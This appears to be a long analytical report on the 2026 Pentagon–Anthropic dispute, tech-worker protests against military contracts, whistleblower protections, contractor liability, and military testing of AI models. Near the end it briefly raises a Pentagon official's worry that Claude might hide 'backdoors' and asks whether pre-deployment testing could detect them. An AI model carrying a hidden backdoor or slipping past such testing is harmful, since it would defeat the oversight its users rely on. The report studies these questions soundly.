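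The government's other conduct also helps Anthropic. Lin thought it contradictory to threaten a company with the Defense Production Act, which treats it as essential, and then to label it a danger. Both can be true, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the customer cannot do without it. But a department that feared hidden sabotage would not want to force the company it suspected to build its next model. It would also be unlikely to tell the company that a deal was close, as Michael did, or to let other officials discuss working with it on the Mythos model, as they did in April.

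In court the government also cited an internal memo, published by The Information, in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater". The memo might make an official trust him less. But it could not have influenced the designation, because the government's index dates the article to March 4, a day after Hegseth signed.

The evidence gives the Pentagon a good reason to stop buying Claude and a fair reason to keep it out of contractors' military work, but very little support for the claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur. The Pentagon might have avoided much of the litigation by using ordinary procurement channels. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, contrasted those channels with the "rarely used" statute the Pentagon chose.

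### Moving off Claude, and the cost to Anthropic

The March 26 injunction did not stop the Pentagon from replacing Claude. Lin had written that the Pentagon could move to other suppliers as long as it did so lawfully, and the section 4713 designation stayed in force. This may be why the government appealed without asking for an emergency stay. It also weakens Lin's later point that the government had shown no harm from five months under the injunction, since the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under section 4713 for nearly all of that time.

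The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September, before the Pentagon had finished the move. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contracts after the designation, but the government's lawyers told Lin that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. The accounts may differ partly over which contracts count as Anthropic's, because the Pentagon got access to Claude mainly through other companies' agreements.

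Anthropic estimated that it would lose much more than the Pentagon had ever paid it directly. It told the California court that the measures together would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers had told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defense work for the Food and Drug Administration.

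The government answered that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in effect by then. The estimate of billions in losses is only Anthropic's own forecast, and it assumes that contractors would have to end all dealings with the company. The section 4713 designation does not affect contractors' civilian business, so the lasting loss should be smaller, unless customers avoid Claude as a precaution.

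Other contractors also had costs. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, argued that the burden on industry had no justified connection to the Pentagon's quarrel with one company. To comply, a firm may have to find out which of its programmers used Claude, on which projects, and whether any of the resulting code is in products it sold to the military.

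### The pending appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with the California ruling.

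As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. That is a small sample, and full courts rarely take up such requests. But a divided panel and a conflicting decision in another court make rehearing more likely.

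The government appealed Lin's March injunction on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final ruling in August. The parties had not settled the Washington case by mid-November, although on the day the designation arrived Michael had thought they were close to a contract. The section 4713 designation remains in force, and asking for a rehearing does not suspend it.

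## Can a company's employees restrain its military work?

Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms. At other companies, most objections have come from engineers and researchers, who have signed letters, occupied offices and resigned. Their clearest success came in 2018, when Google gave up a Pentagon contract, and later campaigns have won much less.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could label objects such as vehicles and buildings. Google joined that year as a subcontractor, supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, and helping the military use them to recognize objects. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive" uses only. Critics replied that finding a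 vehicle on video can be the first step in attacking it.

Gizmodo made the contract public in March 2018. Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, roughly 4,000 people signed, about 5 percent of the workforce at the time. About a dozen resigned. Nine engineers also reportedly refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for more sensitive military work.

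Managers told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Leaked emails later put it at at least $15 million and showed that Google hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google kept working on the project until then.

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The wording left room for argument, since the main purpose of software that labels drone video is not obviously to injure anyone. But the principles had some effect. That October Google dropped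 out of bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. Google also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been the only reason.

The Pentagon continued the project without Google. Press reports in 2019 said that Palantir had taken over Google's part, and in 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project. ChatGPT and Grok now run in that system. Google's employees kept their company out of the project for some years, but there is little sign that they slowed the military for long.

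### Microsoft's headset and Google's Israeli contract

In February 2019 Microsoft employees tried to do what Google's employees had done. In a letter, they asked the company to cancel its contract to adapt the HoloLens headset for soldiers, then worth up to $480 million, and to set up an outside ethics board. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote. More than 50 people had signed when the letter became public. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, answered within days that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. The company had already said that employees with ethical objections could ask to move to other work. It kept the contract and two years later won the much larger production contract.

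Google dealt more harshly with protesters in 2024. On April 16, employees opposed to Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel, held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more over the following week, for a total of about 50 by the organizers' count. The company said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity. The organizers said that some had only been standing nearby, and some of those dismissed complained to the National Labor Relations Board. Google kept the contract after the sit-ins and after nearly 200 employees of its AI lab, Google DeepMind, signed a letter that May asking it to drop its military customers.

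### The campaigns of 2026

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic led employees of rival labs to organize together. On February 28 they published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their companies to refuse contracts that would enable mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees signed it, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*.

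OpenAI had reportedly completed its own Pentagon deal the day before. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees criticized the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, and on March 2 OpenAI published the stronger surveillance terms. Outsiders cannot separate the employees' effect from the customers', but the backlash changed a signed agreement within days.

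On March 9, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. It had 37 signatories, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. *AI Rivals Unite* notes that they signed in a personal capacity. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project. Judge Lin later ruled for Anthropic, although she relied mainly on the government's own words and documents.

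The brief may have had more effect on Google's negotiations. The New York Times reported that month that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief had added to their concern. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) quotes the story as evidence that dissent slowed the deal.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, had helped recruit signatories. His larger plan depended on Dean, because he thought losing a few irreplaceable people would hurt Google far more than losing a hundred ordinary engineers. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Turner also reminded people that in 2018 Dean, Demis Hassabis and DeepMind had pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. At lunch in March, he proposed that Dean lead a new body to review government contracts, but Dean did not take up the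 idea. Turner has not disclosed the rest of their conversation.

In April more than 600 employees, including about 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject all classified work. The number of signatures later rose to around 1,000, but by then Google had signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Nolan reports that under the agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. On this account, Google's terms are weaker than OpenAI's.

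Several people then left. A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts, according to Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Turner had left by July. When Dean's departure became public in August, Turner praised him for honoring his pledge, having earlier criticized him for staying. But Turner acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the deal. Google's AI division had other troubles that month. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive and that several other prominent researchers were leaving.

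Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October. She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also published her employment contract, which barred her for life from disparaging the company. Google dropped the clause for new employees but at first kept it in existing contracts, IBTimes UK reported on November 5 (*Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, 2026). That same week, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticized the company (Breese, 2026, *‘Nice face of the devil’*).

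DeepMind's London staff have meanwhile tried to unionize. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favor of asking Google to recognize the CWU and another union, Unite, according to Computer Weekly. Google pointed out to Fortune (2026) that the vote did not include the whole staff. In May, the company declined to recognize the unions and offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service (Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*).

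On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A CWU official complained that managers had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

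| Campaign | People involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | About 4,000 signers; about a dozen resignations | Google did not renew the contract |
| HoloLens letter, 2019 | More than 50 signers at first | Microsoft kept the contract |
| Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | About 50 dismissed, by the organizers' count | Google kept the contract |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | 573 from Google, 93 from OpenAI | OpenAI tightened its terms after a wider backlash; Google later signed |
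| Brief for Anthropic, March 2026 | 37 signers | Anthropic won in California; the brief's influence is unclear |
| Letter against classified work, April 2026 | About 600 signers, later about 1,000 | Google signed |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 eligible staff | Ballot expected |

### Why Maven was easier to stop

Contract size cannot fully explain why Google gave up Maven. The contract was tiny for a company with annual revenue of more than $100 billion, but so was Google's 2025 Pentagon agreement, which committed only about $2 million at the start. In both cases the company hoped for much more business later. The consequences of refusing had changed more than the size of the contract. In 2018 the Pentagon found other suppliers. By April 2026 Google had seen the government try to drive Anthropic out of the defense industry, and its leaders could tell employees that refusal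 carried legal and business risks.

Google could also leave Maven without breaching its contract, by letting it expire. It has much less freedom under Nimbus, whose terms reportedly penalize the companies for suspending service. The Pentagon is now wary of suppliers who might change their minds, partly because of Maven. The employees' success in 2018 may therefore have made it harder for them to succeed again, because Google had to show the military that its staff could not overturn another deal.

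Publicity has helped in several cases. OpenAI changed its terms after customers joined the protest, and Google gave way on its non-disparagement clause when the clause became news. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 after The Guardian exposed how the unit used them, although it dismissed several employees who had protested that summer. These concessions cost the companies little revenue. The Guardian also gave Microsoft specific evidence that a customer had broken Microsoft's rules, and employees objecting to a future use of Gemini have no such evidence.

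Google has made it harder for employees to spread word of its military work internally. Laura Nolan, a former engineer who resigned over Maven, told a Fortune reporter that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network afterward. A DeepMind researcher told the same reporter that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal because Google never clearly announced it. The roughly 1,000 signatures also represent a much smaller share of the staff than in 2018, since the company has more than doubled in size.

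The evidence on scarce skills is less clear. Laura Nolan thinks that layoffs, and the hope that AI will replace engineers, have weakened tech workers generally. DeepMind's researchers are in a better position. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, reports that Google has had no layoffs at DeepMind in years and worries about losing people. Turner's plan would have tested this leverage well, but there is no public evidence that Dean or anyone of similar rank threatened to leave unless Google refused the deal. A resignation after the signing gives the company much less reason to reconsider than a threat to resign beforehand.

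Employees also now find it harder to withhold work from the military alone. In 2018, engineers could delay a specific project by refusing to build a security feature. A researcher who makes Gemini better at reasoning improves it for both schools and the Pentagon, so she would have to stop working on Gemini to avoid helping the military.

### What secrecy does to dissent

Maven became a scandal because employees and reporters could find out roughly what Google was doing. On a classified network, only people who have clearances and need the information for their work can learn how the customer uses a model. They sign lifelong agreements not to disclose classified information. Their colleagues may know that a contract exists but not whether it involves payroll or targeting.

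Clearances also divide the staff by nationality. The US government normally gives them only to American citizens, so many of the people who build Gemini in London, including Liguori, who is Italian, cannot see how the Pentagon uses it. Employees with strong objections are also unlikely to volunteer for classified work, so those who know the most about it will tend to be less inclined than their colleagues to protest.

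Turner argued that an agreement covering all lawful uses also removes the staff's opportunity to object. Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which he took as a sign that the company sometimes turns projects down. But a review needs a specific project to consider, and once the Pentagon has Gemini for every lawful purpose, it does not have to describe each new project to Google.

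### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees who report wrongdoing have some legal protection, mostly when they use official channels. The main statute for defense contractors, 10 U.S.C. 4701, bars companies from punishing employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract, gross waste or mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement, the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, but not to journalists. An employee who is punished for a protected report complains first to the Pentagon's inspector general and can later go to court.

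The statute excludes disclosures about the intelligence agencies' activities. Separate rules protect those agencies' contractors when they report to inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees, but give the contractors much less access to the courts. Officials may not revoke a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure, but this ban is hard to enforce because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that decisions about who may hold a clearance belong largely to the executive branch. Losing a clearance can end a career in classified work even if the company wants to keep the employee.

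The statute also may not cover other transaction agreements, because it refers to contracts and grants, and procurement law treats these agreements as neither ordinary procurement contracts nor grants. A court might read "contract" broadly enough to include them, and the parties can write whistleblower protections into the agreement, but an engineer deciding whether to speak would want more certainty. The False Claims Act is a partial substitute, since it protects employees who try to stop fraud against the government whatever the form of the agreement. It could help someone who knew that a lab had faked its test results, but not someone who thought the military was misusing a model that worked as promised.

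Suppose an OpenAI engineer stationed with a military command sees analysts use the model to track Americans with purchased location data. OpenAI's agreement with the military forbids this, but no statute clearly does. The engineer could report it as an abuse of authority to the inspector general or a cleared member of a congressional committee. Whether the law would then prevent OpenAI from moving her to another job depends on how a court classifies the agreement and her complaint. If she gave classified details to a newspaper, she could go to prison, even if the tracking was illegal.

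The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to address a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Protection would depend on a person's work on AI more than on the type of government agreement involved. Employees could not sign these rights away. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

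California's SB 53, a 2025 law, protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, the kind of activity an "any lawful use" clause covers.

British law voids any contract term that would prevent a legally protected disclosure, such as one about a crime or a danger to health, so Google could not have used its lifetime clause against an employee who properly reported either. But Liguori mainly objected to Google doing this work at all. That is criticism of a policy, which the law may not protect, so Google's promise not to enforce the clause gave her more protection than the statute did.

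### Should employees have a say?

The main argument against these campaigns, which Nadella made in his 2019 reply, is that nobody elected the employees who want to set the limits. The democratic case for the "any lawful use" clause rests on the same point. Many of the engineers are not citizens of the country whose military they want to restrain. They also disagree among themselves, and a few hundred signatures do not show what the other employees think. If a small group with rare skills could veto a contract, it would have power over national defense without responsibility for the consequences.

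The usual reply is that employees are free to refuse their own labor. A government that needs engineers can hire willing ones, as the Pentagon did after Maven. This is a good defense of an employee who resigns or asks for another project, but a weaker defense of the DeepMind unions' original demands, which included ending all use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. Employees who demand that are also trying to decide what their colleagues and employer may do. Still, companies choose their customers all the time, and employees who try to persuade their managers take no power from voters.

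Turner proposed a way to give staff a say but not a veto. The review body he wanted Dean to head would have seven members, two of them from Google's cloud business. It would advise on government contracts and could delay one by up to ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but his decision would have to appear in an annual report to the company's AI employees. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, and Turner says they never gave him an assessment. The Pentagon might well have objected to even a short delay, but Google could have adopted the internal report without asking the Pentagon.

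The DeepMind union now wants employees to have the right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds, according to Steinhorn. The argument about refusing one's own labor supports this demand much better than it supports a ban on military customers. Google's lawyers answer that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The British procedure for compulsory recognition supports their position, since it covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. Even if the unions win the ballot, they will probably need Google's consent, or the threat of a strike, to bargain over military work.

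## Does contractor status make a lab more or less careful about safety?

Lab employees have mostly objected to what the military might do with their models, but military work can also change how carefully a lab builds and tests them. The Pentagon dislikes refusals and can play rival labs off against each other, and its suppliers get some protection from lawsuits. But suppliers also go through security vetting, and the military tests their models. The evidence that these pressures exist is much better than the evidence that any of them has made a model safer or more dangerous.

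### Competition over terms

When Hegseth gave Anthropic's leaders his ultimatum on February 24, 2026, he told them that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, according to Judge Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The threat to replace Anthropic had only just become credible. Five days earlier, Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported. News of xAI's classified agreement came out the day before the meeting.

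A simple game shows why one willing rival matters so much. Two labs compete for a contract worth 100. Each decides, before it knows the other's choice, whether to keep a usage restriction or drop it. If both offer the same terms, they split the contract equally. If only one drops the restriction, it wins the whole contract. Keeping the restriction is also worth v to a lab, whether or not it gets any of the work. That value might come from its founders' convictions, its ability to hire, or the trust of its other customers. One lab's payoffs are then:

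| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps | 50 + v | v |
| Lab drops | 100 | 50 |

If the rival keeps the restriction, the lab earns 50 + v by keeping it too and 100 by dropping it, so it keeps the restriction only if v exceeds 50. If the rival drops it, the lab earns v by keeping it and 50 by dropping it, so the threshold is 50 whatever the rival does. If v is 40 for both labs, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both drop the restriction and earn 50 each, although each would have earned 90 if both had kept it.

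Now suppose that a lab that holds out alone suffers a penalty P, as Anthropic did when the government excluded it from defense work. Its payoff for holding out alone falls to v − P, and the other payoffs stay the same. With v = 60 and P = 20, they become:

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps | 110 | 40 |
| Lab drops | 100 | 50 |

Without the penalty, a lab with v = 60 would keep its restriction whatever its rival did. With the penalty, it does better by keeping the restriction only if the rival keeps its own. If the lab thinks the rival will do so with probability q, keeping the restriction is worth 110q + 40(1 − q) and dropping it is worth 100q + 50(1 − q), so the lab should keep it only if q is above one half. If the penalty rises to 50, q must be above 0.8.

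A penalty can therefore change the behavior of labs that never incur it. "We Will Not Be Divided," an open letter from Google and OpenAI employees, was in effect an attempt to raise q. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, which would instead remove the reward for undercutting the others.

The game assumes that the labs choose once and at the same time, know the payoffs, and value the restriction equally. It also assumes that the restriction is all or nothing and the contract is fixed in size. The value of 100 has to include business the labs hope to win later, since the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each lab at the start.

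The most doubtful assumption is that the Pentagon would accept the restriction if both labs insisted on it. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. If the Pentagon would rather buy from neither lab, two labs that both keep the restriction earn only v, or 60, each, while a lab that drops it alone earns 100. With the penalty also in place, each lab does better by dropping the restriction whatever its rival does.

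One lab is also unlikely to win everything. Michael, the under secretary, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that getting several was now the "number one idea", Vincent reported. Suppose that a lab that alone drops its restriction wins 70 and the holdout still gets 30. Without a penalty, the threshold for keeping the restriction falls from 50 to 20. Using several suppliers could therefore make restrictions much easier to keep, but only if the Pentagon let suppliers have different terms. It has not done so for Anthropic. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon left the company out of the classified agreements of May 1 because of the dispute over its restrictions.

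The events of 2026 fit the game fairly well, but they do not prove that competition made the other labs sign. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military work two years earlier, and xAI had never shown much interest in restrictions. The labs also compete to look safe. A day after signing, OpenAI publicly claimed that its deal had better safeguards than Anthropic's (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026). When customers objected, it tightened its terms within days. In the game's terms, publicity raises v, but it does so more effectively for contract language, which a company can publish, than for a model's behavior on a classified network.

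### Pressure for fewer refusals

Labs train models to refuse some requests because the person asking might do harm with the answer. They rule out other uses because the model isn't good enough for them. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Removing a refusal can be harmless in the first case if the user is a vetted analyst with a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't make the model better at a task it does badly.

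Both reasons could apply in Biddle's example, in which the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to rank targets for drone strikes. A lab that wants targeting work has to remove that refusal, and then the quality of the ranking matters a great deal.

A hypothetical example shows how removing refusals can increase errors. Suppose analysts send a model 1,000 requests. The commercial version refuses 100 of them and gets 2 percent of the other 900 wrong, which makes 18 errors. A government version answers all 1,000. The 100 extra requests are harder, and it gets 20 percent of them wrong, which brings the total to 38 errors. That is more than twice as many, even though the model is no less accurate on any type of request. Accepting 20 more errors to get 80 more correct answers is reasonable for summarizing public documents but could be a terrible decision for choosing targets.

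The only direct evidence that the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" is the disputed draft, and the department says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The refusals that Anthropic fixed at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) are better documented. Anthropic says its government customers otherwise gave only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Customers are likely to report refusals more often than wrong answers, because a user notices a refusal at once but may not notice a confident error. If labs adjust their models mainly in response to complaints, they will tend to reduce refusals faster than errors.

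A lab can, to some extent, make a model refuse less without making it less careful by improving how well it tells legitimate requests from harmful ones. Nobody has published the measurements that would show whether the labs did this for their government models.

### The government contractor defense

A company that sells a faulty product usually has to worry about lawsuits, which gives it a reason to be careful. Military suppliers worry less because of the government contractor defense, a doctrine that can protect a supplier from suits over a design the government approved.

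The government contractor defense comes from the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but could not get out of the aircraft and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch should have opened inward, because water pressure held an outward-opening hatch shut. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the award.

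Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a 5–4 majority, began from the Federal Tort Claims Act. This law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but makes an exception for officials' policy judgments. Choosing a military design is such a judgment, Scalia reasoned, because it can mean trading safety against effectiveness in combat. If people could sue the manufacturer over that choice instead, it would raise its prices and the government would pay anyway. State law therefore gives way, and the supplier is not liable for a design defect, when:

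- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Scalia added the duty to warn because the government contractor defense would otherwise give manufacturers a reason to hide risks, since disclosing a risk might lose them the contract and hiding it would carry no liability.

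He also gave two examples of cases the protection does not cover. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way the hatch opens, and the manufacturer remains liable. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both requirements.

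### Combat and the latest Supreme Court ruling

The Tort Claims Act has another exception, for claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in wartime. The exception covers only the government, but several federal appeals courts used it to protect contractors working under military command. In practice, this gave companies in a war zone very broad protection from tort claims.

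The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative employed by a Fluor subcontractor, set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. The company had let Nayeb check out tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb, and nobody noticed his absence for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. The blast fractured the skull of Winston Hencely, a soldier, who sued Fluor under South Carolina law.

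The lower courts dismissed his case because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court revived it, 6 to 3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a contractor's protection covers what the government directed it to do, and that Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that such trials would put military decisions before juries, since Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base.

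The ruling also undercuts similar decisions in other appeals courts, including the D.C. Circuit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026). Congress could restore the broader protection by statute or narrow it further. Contractors expected to rethink how they handle risk and set prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

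### A model that errs after a request for fewer refusals

Suppose the Pentagon asks a lab to stop its model from refusing questions about explosives. A soldier asks the model how to make a damaged shell safe, follows its incorrect instructions, and loses a hand. Soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries in the line of duty, so he sues the lab.

A plaintiff might argue that the model should have refused to answer. Refusing would have conflicted with what the Pentagon asked for, so the contractor defense could apply, but much depends on how the Pentagon asked. A written list of explosives questions that the model must answer, together with test results that officials approved, might count as a precise specification. "Minimal refusal rates" probably would not, because the supplier can achieve them in its own way, as it can with an air conditioner's cooling capacity. The defense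 is also harder for the lab to use because officials can approve only how a language model behaved in tests, not its "design" in the way that an engineer approves a drawing of a hatch.

The soldier's stronger argument is that the answer was wrong. The contract required the model to answer, but it did not require errors, so the lab could have satisfied both the contract and state law with a model that gave correct instructions for handling the shell. If the lab had satisfied the Pentagon by switching off refusals in an otherwise ordinary commercial model, it would also have trouble avoiding the rule on stock products. And if its own tests had shown frequent errors on such questions and it had not told the Pentagon, it would lose the defense. The soldier would still have to show that state law treats a model's answer as a defective product, or that the lab was negligent, and courts have little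 experience with either question.

A lab is better protected from lawsuits if its model's error leads to an airstrike. Suppose the model wrongly labels a house as a weapons store, an officer approves the target, and the survivors sue. The military decided to attack the house, and the Supreme Court left open the possibility of protecting contractors from suits that challenge such decisions. The survivors could argue instead that the lab built the model carelessly, which nobody in the military ordered it to do. To prove this, they would need the model's prompts and answers, which the government would probably classify.

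OpenAI's engineers on military sites are providing a service, as Fluor was, when they install and configure systems. If an engineer left out a safeguard the Pentagon had required, OpenAI could not easily claim that it was only carrying out orders.

Current law rewards a lab for getting instructions in writing and for warning the Pentagon about known dangers. But once a lab has warned the Pentagon and received its approval, it has much less legal reason to fix the danger. Because the rule covers only dangers the lab knows about, it also gives the lab little reason to look for others. Liability therefore probably makes a lab more careful about paperwork than about the model. This inference rests on cases about a helicopter and a military base, and a court could treat software quite differently.

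### The Defense Production Act's liability shield

Companies that the government compels to supply something may get broader protection. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, provides that nobody is liable for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under it. The provision's heading in the U.S. Code, "Liability for compliance with invalid regulations," suggests that one purpose is to protect a company that obeys an order later found invalid. The wording is broad enough to cover more, but as of 2020 no court had explicitly held that it blocks injury suits against manufacturers.

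The shield would not help a lab that voluntarily signed an ordinary contract and then agreed to make its model refuse fewer requests. The act lets officials give a contract priority over the supplier's other orders, and a lab with such a contract might try to rely on the shield. But that priority governs when the supplier delivers, while the soldier's complaint is about what the model told him.

If Hegseth had carried out his threat, the lab with the most doubts about safety could have had the least to fear from a lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI thought he was probably relying on Title I, the part of the act that compels companies to accept and prioritize orders. If such an order had forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions, and the courts had allowed it, the company would have had a strong claim to immunity for harm that resulted from removing them. OpenAI, which agreed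 to the terms of its contract, would have had a weaker claim.

The Defense Production Act's liability shield has no expiry date, but Congress last extended most of the act only until September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The shield is useful only if the government can still issue the orders it covers.

### Testing by the military

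Military testing is the best evidence that a contractor's models get more scrutiny than they otherwise would. When the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate a new Claude model, they compare its answers with model baselines and human-written answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this testing and only responds to feedback and requests. This account comes from Anthropic's declarations in its lawsuit, and the government did not rebut it.

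A deployed Claude model is static, so the testers do not have to worry that the lab will change it after they test it, but any flaw they missed also remains.

The court record describes the testing procedure but gives no results, so it does not show how often models fail or whether a bad score has ever delayed one. It also covers only Anthropic. The Pentagon may well test ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the same way, but the ruling does not establish this.

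In court, the government showed little faith in its own tests. Michael warned in his memo on Anthropic that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin observed that the administrative record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment could not find them. If the tests are reliable, Michael's warning is much weaker. If they are not, they offer little assurance about other labs' models either, since the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other opaque model.

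The January memo's goal of fielding new models within 30 days also leaves testers less time than they might like. Michael wants several models in a market that changes "every month", or "maybe every week", which adds to their work because each new version of each model needs its own evaluation. A month may be enough to check for security holes and poor summaries, but it is probably too short to find rare failures in a system that people will use in a war.

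### Security requirements

Security requirements push more clearly toward caution. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its facility clearance. It also won approval for Claude in June 2025 at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services, and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. The court described these as the highest levels of cloud certification for sensitive but unclassified information.

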